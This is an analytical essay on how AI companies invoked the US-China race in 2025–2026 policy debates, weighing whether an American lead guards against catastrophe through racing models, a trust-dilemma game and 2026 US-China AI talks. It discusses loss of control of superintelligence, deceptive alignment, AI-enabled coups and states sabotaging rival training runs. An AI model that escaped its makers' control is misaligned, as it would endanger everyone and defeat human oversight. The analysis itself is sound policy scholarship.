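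On 4 February, two weeks after the release of DeepSeek's R1, Manyika and Hassabis (2025) announced a revision of Google's AI principles in *Responsible AI*. Google had written the original principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work for the Pentagon on analyzing drone video. Those principles listed four kinds of AI the company would not pursue: technology likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violated accepted international norms, and anything whose purpose broke international law or human rights. The new principles had no such list, and Manyika and Hassabis did not mention that the pledge on weapons was gone.

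They justified the revision by citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". Democracies should lead in AI, they wrote, and companies and governments that shared democratic values should cooperate on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". They did not name China, but few readers can have doubted that they meant it. They also proposed a smaller group of partners than Hassabis had in 2023, when he wanted a body like the IPCC, to which nearly every government belongs.

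Google replaced the list with a promise to judge projects case by case. It said it would stay consistent with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" and ask whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its risks. It would also consider whether the work required custom development or relied on widely available, general-purpose technology, a distinction that probably makes it easier for Google to sell armies the tools it sells to other customers.

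Much of what the 2018 weapons pledge covered was far from catastrophic. But Schmidt's example of catastrophic risk was an AI system with direct access to weapons, and a company that refuses to build weapons can't contribute directly to that danger. Google loosened this limit on itself because others were racing. In the same post, it announced that its safety framework now covered deceptive alignment, a form of loss of control, and recommended stronger security against theft of its models. Manyika and Hassabis, who had both signed the extinction statement, were adding these precautions while removing the weapons pledge.

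Within about a week, Hassabis warned in Paris that a race would make AI harder to keep safe. The two positions are consistent if he believed that the race had already begun and that the world would be safer if democracies won it, but he did not make that argument in the post.

### Smith's testimony on winning the race

The Senate Commerce Committee chose the subject of its 8 May 2025 hearing, "Winning the AI Race". Ted Cruz, its Republican chairman, said in his opening statement that America had to beat China and that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported paternalistic rules, according to the committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat, also wanted America to win and warned of "another Huawei", referring to the Chinese maker of telephone networks, so executives who talked about China were pleasing both parties.

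In his written testimony, *Winning the AI Race*, Smith (2025) called the committee's phrase apt and divided the race into innovation, adoption and exports. He repeated his 2023 argument about adoption, this time with electricity as the main example. He wrote that the United States overtook Britain because it used electricity and machine tools more broadly than any other country.

Smith's new example was Huawei. American and European companies had defined the international standards for telecommunications equipment, but then Huawei, subsidized by the Chinese government, sold its products across the developing world. By 2020 those products were the backbone of many countries' networks, and the first Trump administration had to deal with the security consequences. Smith saw early signs that China wanted to do the same with AI by offering cheap chips and promising to build data centers. He argued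 that a country that standardized on Chinese AI would probably keep depending on it.

Smith warned of a loss of markets, influence and security. He did not discuss catastrophic risk in his written testimony, and he did not ask for the licenses or safety brakes he had recommended to senators twenty months earlier. He used responsible development mainly as a selling point, since other countries would buy American AI only if they trusted it.

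Smith said slightly more about safety aloud. He asked whether the industry was trying to build machines that were better than people or machines that helped people become better, and answered that it "needs to be the latter", according to Axios (2025). When Cantwell asked the witnesses whether the country needed NIST standards, Smith said yes, while Altman thought they could help but weren't necessary, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025). Smith also told the senators that Microsoft did not let its employees use DeepSeek's app because it worried about data going to China and propaganda in the app's answers.

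Lima-Strong (2025), in *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness*, wrote that the witnesses urged a "hands-off approach". The phrase describes Smith's views on regulation better than his wider views on government, because he wanted Washington to speed up permits, help train half a million electricians over a decade, pay for more basic research, open its data to developers and use more AI itself.

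### Nvidia, the Diffusion rule and Huang's predictions

The Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion rule on 13 January 2025. It did not restrict chip sales to 18 close allies and partners, or orders of up to roughly 1,700 advanced processors. For most other countries that officials did not consider hostile, it capped total purchases at about 50,000 processors per country, with higher limits for buyers that met security standards or whose governments made agreements with Washington. The rule also restricted who could receive the files of the most advanced closed models. The White House argued that powerful AI in the wrong hands could help people develop weapons of mass destruction, attack computer networks and carry out mass surveillance.

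In *NVIDIA Releases Statement on Biden Administration's "AI Diffusion" Rule*, Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, responded with an argument about competitiveness. He called the rule "misguided" and a "regulatory morass", said that its "anti-China" purpose was a disguise, and complained that it covered technology already found in gaming PCs. The exemption for orders of up to 1,700 processors, far more than anyone needs to play games, dealt with much of that complaint. Finkle claimed that the rule would not reduce any threat, but he did not discuss weapons or cyberattacks. A week before the second Trump administration began, he praised the first and looked forward to a return to its policies.

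Huang wanted China's programmers to use Nvidia's chips so that China would depend on American technology. In August 2025 he said about half the world's AI researchers were in China and the market there was worth $50 billion to Nvidia. In October he said the United States could win the AI race if the whole world, including China's developers, used Nvidia's systems, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says China is Going to Win AI Race*.

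Jensen Huang's forecasts changed much more than his policy position did. At Nvidia's Washington conference in late October 2025, he said that America could lose the race but was "well ahead today". On 5 November, he told the *Financial Times* in London that "China is going to win the AI race". He complained that American states might produce "50 new regulations" while Beijing subsidized energy for companies that used Chinese chips. He also blamed Western cynicism and export restrictions, according to Nolan's *Is China about to win the AI race?* (2025). Hours later he issued a statement that China was "nanoseconds behind America" and that it was vital for America to win developers worldwide, as Axios reported in *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025).

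Chinese AI can't have advanced and fallen back as much as Huang's remarks implied in about a week, so they are poor evidence of how he rated China's chances. But they consistently supported what Nvidia wanted, which was more energy, fewer state laws and permission to sell. His case for exports depended little on who was ahead, because he could argue either that exports would preserve America's lead or that restrictions were causing it to fall behind.

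Beijing's behavior also made Huang's theory harder to believe. After Washington reopened sales of some chips in July 2025, the Chinese government shut Nvidia out and announced a security review, and Huang put his market share in China at zero, according to Quartz's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang backtracks after saying 'China is going to win'*. A government trying to avoid dependence on American chips may not become dependent just because Nvidia can sell them. Huang could answer that the earlier bans had taught Beijing to avoid Nvidia. *Will China win the AI race?* (Starrs and Slabaugh, 2025) reports his similar warning that the ban on the best chips would spur Beijing to close the gap.

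By September 2026 he was speaking more warmly of China, telling CBS News that he loved its leaders' wish for their country to prosper and wanted to talk to President Xi Jinping about global standards for AI. He still objected to bans on selling American technology there, but accepted that American AI companies could not work with China in areas such as defense.

### One premise, several export policies

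Anthropic, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft all believed that America should stay ahead of China, but they drew different conclusions about chip sales. Anthropic thought China's shortage of advanced chips was America's main advantage, so it wanted Washington to allow fewer sales to China. Nvidia thought the advantage lay in having the world's programmers use American products, so it wanted to sell more chips there. When Anthropic cited cases of chip smuggling in the spring of 2025, Nvidia accused it of telling tall tales.

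The cloud companies wanted something different because they build data centers abroad and fill them with Nvidia's chips. Although Google complained about the burden the Diffusion rule put on cloud providers, it told the White House that it supported the rule's national security aims. Microsoft's Brad Smith asked the administration to drop the numerical caps and keep the security standards for data centers. He wrote that the caps applied to friendly countries such as Switzerland, Poland, India and the United Arab Emirates, where customers might turn to Chinese suppliers. The caps could also limit Microsoft's plans, because it had a partnership with the Emirati AI company G42.

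That warning resembles the argument Smith had resisted in 2023, when Dally said that buyers would go elsewhere. Smith's two positions don't quite contradict each other, because in 2023 he was talking about customers who would abuse the technology. He also still wanted secure data centers to be a condition of exports, which was part of his earlier proposal.

The cloud companies were less supportive of Nvidia's own sales to China. In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Microsoft publicly supported the GAIN AI Act, a bill to make chipmakers serve American customers before exporting advanced chips to China, and that Amazon's cloud division had privately told Senate staff that it did too. The bill would have given both companies easier access to scarce chips. Anthropic's support for export controls also suited its business, because the controls slow its Chinese competitors. These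 companies may all have believed what they said about national security, but none asked for an export policy that would obviously cost it money.

### Who added competition and who replaced risk with it

A company has added competition with China to its account of risk if it still warns the same kind of audience about catastrophic harm. It has replaced its earlier warnings if it used to warn that audience about AI itself and now warns only about China.

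| Company | How it used competition in 2025 | Export policy it wanted | Effect on its account of catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Democracies should lead | Lighter burden on cloud providers | Added, but loss of control missing in Washington |
| Microsoft | China may repeat Huawei's success | No caps, security standards kept | Replaced in Smith's Senate testimony |
| Amazon | Little said in public | Reportedly backed priority for American buyers | Too little evidence |
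| Nvidia | China may win over the world's developers | Wider sales, including to China | Nothing to replace |
| Anthropic | Democracies must keep the lead | Tighter controls | Added |

Of the four companies, Google most clearly added competition to the AI risks it already discussed, because Manyika and Hassabis wrote about both competition and deceptive alignment in one post. Google also discussed competition alongside catastrophic risk in its filing the next month, but left out loss of control.

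Anthropic went further than Google in treating competition with China and the risks of AI as equally urgent. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on the Paris AI Action Summit*, Amodei said he wanted the next summit to focus on democracies' lead in AI, the technology's risks and its economic effects.

Nvidia had no earlier warning about AI risk to withdraw. Huang's 2025 claims were a more forceful version of Dally's 2023 testimony, with China in place of Singapore.

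Microsoft is the best example of competition replacing safeguards. Smith held the same post when he testified to senators in 2023 and 2025, but he dropped licensing and safety brakes from his second testimony. Part of the difference comes from the committees, since the first had asked how to regulate AI and the second how to win the AI race. But Cantwell's question about standards gave Smith a chance to discuss safeguards at the second hearing without leaving the subject, and he gave her a one-word answer. He had argued for both rapid adoption and licensing in 2023, so the race with China did not force him to choose between them. In October 2026 he was asking for compulsory rules again, while Washington was as anxious about China as ever.

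## The argument that an American lead over China is the main safeguard

Smith and Huang wanted America to lead in customers and programmers. Some people who take catastrophic risk far more seriously than Huang also want America to lead, because they think only the leading country has time to be careful. The US-lead argument is the claim that an American lead over China in AI is the main safeguard against an AI catastrophe. If it is right, an executive who stopped asking for safety rules and started talking about beating China may still have been promoting safety.

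### The case for staying ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument at length in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He predicted that superintelligence would give its owner a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2025). He also feared that a dictatorship with superintelligence could rule permanently. He therefore argued that the United States should compete fiercely and "cash in" part of its lead when safety required it, for example by doing extra alignment work while AI was rapidly improving itself. Washington could then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength, according to the summary in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).

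Amodei made a similar case that October. He wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to "achieve robust military superiority" and hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen used the same fear to oppose safety regulation. He wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That line alone is only an argument for winning. Aschenbrenner's version is an argument about safety because it includes a point at which America slows down.

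His version depends on five premises:

- Somebody will build very advanced AI whatever America does.
- Misuse and coercion are less likely if America leads.
- America can keep its lead.
- Americans will spend the lead on safety.
- Moving faster does not add much to the risk of loss of control.

Executives at the four companies have endorsed only parts of this argument. Manyika and Hassabis came closest when they wrote that democracies should lead in AI, but they did not say that the leader should later slow down. Huang held that buyers will find other suppliers, a commercial version of the premise that somebody will build the technology anyway, but he wanted to sell China the chips on which much of the American lead depends. None of them seems to have said how large a lead would be enough, or what his company would do with it.

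### Whether somebody will build it anyway

Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had criticized the Paris summit, concluded that the story of China racing America to superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, agree that China does not yet appear to be in such a race. They see neither the secrecy nor the strict technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they think Washington's loosening of chip controls is hard to reconcile with a race. Transformer, drawing on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, reports that the biggest technology companies have promoted the story in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings.

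The companies' motives don't settle whether the story is true. The US-lead argument requires only that China or somebody else would build superintelligence if America stopped, not that China is racing today. Rendall and colleagues accept that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. They also cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries.

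For now, a superintelligence project would probably need enormous data centers, which few states could build. Katzke and Futerman think the United States and its allies are uniquely placed to build them, with China a possible competitor. An agreement between two governments could therefore delay the technology for years, even if it could not prevent it forever. Rendall and colleagues add that talk of a race could help cause one, because China may feel compelled to race if it hears often enough that America is racing.

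### Whether it matters who leads

Most people in democracies would rather not live under an unelected government that controlled superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman agree that a world dominated by the United States would be better than one dominated by China or Russia if the United States kept its present character, but they doubt it would. If superintelligence could defeat any foreign army, the company, project leader or security agency that controlled it would also have a decisive advantage over the rest of America, which would make a coup much easier.

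A defender could answer that courts, Congress and elections give Americans some protection, while in China Xi Jinping already holds power with few checks. That is a good reason to prefer an American lead but a weaker reason to hurry, because courts and legislators have less chance to supervise a project that the government runs quickly and in secret.

Which country leads matters less for misuse by terrorists, because they would use whichever capable model they could get, and the Chinese company DeepSeek gave its model away even though China was behind. An American lead might still give governments some time to prepare before freely available models become as dangerous as the leading ones.

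### Whether America can keep the lead and would spend it

*The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, describes open models repeatedly catching up with the best ones within a few months. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said America still has an advantage but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

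The American government has tightened its chip restrictions on China but has also suggested it might loosen them. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centers. Shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now require licenses, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. That same week Trump suggested that Nvidia might sell China its Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

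Katzke and Futerman also argue that China will keep pace if its spies can steal the files of an American model. If they cannot, China may decide that its only chance is to attack the project before it is finished. A thief would still need a great many chips to run a stolen model, as supporters of chip controls could point out, but the lead would then depend on controls that Trump has already loosened once.

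Even a secure lead would protect people only if the United States gave up part of it by slowing development. Rendall and colleagues write that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would follow its makers' intentions. This is a little harsh, since the AI Action Plan included research on controlling AI systems and officials can now examine frontier models under a voluntary arrangement. But neither measure would slow American developers.

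Katzke and Futerman have a better objection. They argue that China would tolerate an American superintelligence project only if it did not understand the stakes, did not know how far the project had got, or believed it could win the race itself. They think the first two are unlikely. If China believes it can win, the race must be close, and America has no lead to spare.

A country's lead is also different from a company's. Google might be well ahead of every Chinese developer and still feel unable to slow down because Anthropic and OpenAI are ahead of it. Washington could slow all the American developers together, but it could do so without fear only if China were far behind. This is probably the strongest use of a national lead, but it requires the federal regulation that the companies spent 2025 opposing.

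### Whether speed makes loss of control more likely

Katzke and Futerman think the argument for a US lead undermines itself. Superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if AI improved extremely fast near the end of the race, since otherwise other countries would catch up. But such rapid improvement would give researchers very little time to find ways of controlling the new systems. Rendall and colleagues add that a race takes money and researchers away from safety, discourages countries from cooperating on it, and encourages secrecy.

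An advocate of racing could say that the risk depends mainly on how hard AI is to control. Hurrying does little harm if control is easy, and delaying very capable models may not help much if researchers must study them to learn how to control them. The evidence does not settle how hard control is, because experts still disagreed in early 2025 about whether losing control was plausible. It is easier to show how competition could make developers careless than to show how hard control will be.

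### The racing model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

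A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, all the teams choose the same *s* in equilibrium, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning.

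If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, so it gains ε*se*/*μ*. But it might have won anyway, and then it has added ε to the chance of disaster for nothing, at an expected cost of ε/*n*. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If *μ* is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise more rivals and more enmity both make the winner less safe.

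Now suppose that everyone's capability is public and the best team leads the second by Δ. To overtake, the second team would have to choose a safety level Δ below the leader's. It would then get *s* − Δ from winning, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) from letting the leader win. Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses

*s* = Δ/*e*

or complete safety if its lead is larger than *e*. This is Aschenbrenner's claim in mathematical form, since a larger lead lets the leader be safer. But halving the enmity has the same effect on safety as doubling the lead. The lead that matters is also the one over the nearest rival, which for an American company may well be another American company.

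The table gives the chance of disaster when *μ* = 1, worked out from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race was safest when teams knew neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and a leader that knows its rival is close behind cuts precautions. Sharing information can still make the race safer when enmity is low, as the second row shows. AI developers publish test results for their models, so the real race is probably closer to the right-hand column than to the left.

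These percentages are not estimates of the real danger. In the model, there is a single winner, every team dislikes every other team equally, and the teams cannot make agreements, though Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between nations and merging rival projects. The model also takes enmity as given. Someone who thinks Chinese superintelligence would be a disaster will say American enmity is high for good reason, so the choice between racing and slowing depends on how bad a Chinese victory would be.

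### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Let *a* be the chance of losing control of advanced AI, *q* the chance that the United States leads, and *b* the chance of catastrophe if a rival leads and nobody loses control. Then

Total risk = *a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)*b*

Suppose that racing gives *a* = 0.10 and *q* = 0.9, while slowing down alone gives *a* = 0.05 and *q* = 0.7. The total risk is 0.10 + 0.09*b* for racing and 0.05 + 0.285*b* for slowing. Racing is safer only if 0.195*b* is more than 0.05, or *b* is above about 0.26.

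| Chance of catastrophe if a rival leads (*b*) | Total risk from racing | Total risk from slowing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10.9% | 7.9% |
| 0.26 | 12.3% | 12.4% |
| 0.50 | 14.5% | 19.3% |

Small changes in the assumptions greatly change how high *b* must be for racing to be safer. The threshold would be 0.5 if racing raised the chance of losing control to 0.15 instead of 0.10, or if slowing shrank America's lead less and left *q* at 0.8. If slowing shrank the lead more and *q* fell to 0.5, the threshold would be about 0.13.

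The formula also leaves out the chance that an American leader would cause a catastrophe by misuse. If that chance were 0.10, the threshold for *b* would rise from 0.26 to about 0.33.

If China also slowed down, so that *a* fell to 0.05 and *q* stayed at 0.9, the total risk would be 0.05 + 0.095*b*. That is lower than the risk from racing, whatever the value of *b*. The US-lead argument is therefore strongest when the only alternative is for America to slow down alone.

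The value of *b* is partly a moral judgment. Permanent rule by a foreign dictatorship need not involve mass death, and people disagree about whether it would be as bad as extinction. When scientists wondered whether the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton said that slavery under the Nazis would be better than risking the end of mankind. Anyone who agrees with Compton will choose a low value for *b*. In their example, Katzke and Futerman treat losing control and falling under Chinese domination as equally bad. They expect a government that cares most about its own survival to do the same.

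### Why the race may be a trap

In that example, the American government thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if America does not. If the government considers losing control and China building superintelligence equally terrible, it will race. But if it could be confident that China would hold back, it would rather not build superintelligence.

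Katzke and Futerman therefore call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. In their illustration, both countries get a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too.

That is why they think inspections need not be perfect. They expect satellites to spot the huge data centers, and auditors, whistleblowers and controls built into chips to catch much of the rest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also argues, with a mathematical model, that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026).

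The conclusion depends on governments believing in the danger. A president who is sure that America would control superintelligence might prefer winning the race to mutual restraint, and no inspection would persuade him to hold back. Trump, who has called the danger a hoax, might see it that way. Katzke and Futerman assume that leaders are rational and well informed, so they explain why a government that understood the risks should cooperate, but not how to deal with one that dismisses them.

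### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect rival states to stop one another from building superintelligence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is the former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. They argue that a state racing for superintelligence threatens every other state because it could either lose control of the technology and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate the others. Its rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project.

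*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to gain dominance through AI. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run to physical attacks on data centers. To keep this deterrence stable, the paper recommends that governments make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centers far from cities, and allow each other some view of what happens inside. It also recommends that states keep AI chips away from terrorists and use AI to strengthen their own economies.

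Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal is hard to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's because they expect rivals to attack a lead big enough to "cash in". Wang's position is striking because Transformer counts him among the Silicon Valley leaders who have argued for years that America must win the race.

In July 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum called deterrence promising because it would slow both sides instead of speeding them up (*Against racing to AGI*, 2025). But they expected it to delay advanced AI rather than stop it, and they worried about escalation. If developers learned to protect their projects from cyberattacks, the only threat left would be missiles. They and Rendall later doubted that a nuclear power would go to war over another's research if it seemed harmless, though they thought it might if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. By then there might be little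 time to negotiate.

### The US-China dialogue

The best evidence on whether the US and China can coordinate on AI comes from 2026. In 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little further cooperation followed, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. At a Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI. In Washington that September, they added a channel for warning each other about serious incidents and scheduled the next talks for November, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

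Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the US-China AI talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). On 10 November he said he also expected both sides to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sputnik is Russian state media, but HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) gives the same account.

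When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, Bessent told CNBC (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). The same day, Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting that America opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). The talks produced no major breakthrough, and Beijing was threatening to retaliate over the new chip rules (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

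The two governments made these agreements while fighting over chips, which is good evidence that rivalry does not make all cooperation impossible. The agreements are much weaker evidence that America and China could slow AI development together, because neither has accepted limits on what its developers may build or agreed to inspections. McGuire thought the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

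When the two leaders announced the warning channel, even that had no starting date, no definition of the incidents that would trigger a warning and no agreement on what each side would share, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger. He said both governments would first need domestic systems that require their major AI companies to report serious incidents. Smith asked for such a requirement in October 2026, but the accord that Google and Nvidia had signed at the White House two weeks earlier was voluntary.
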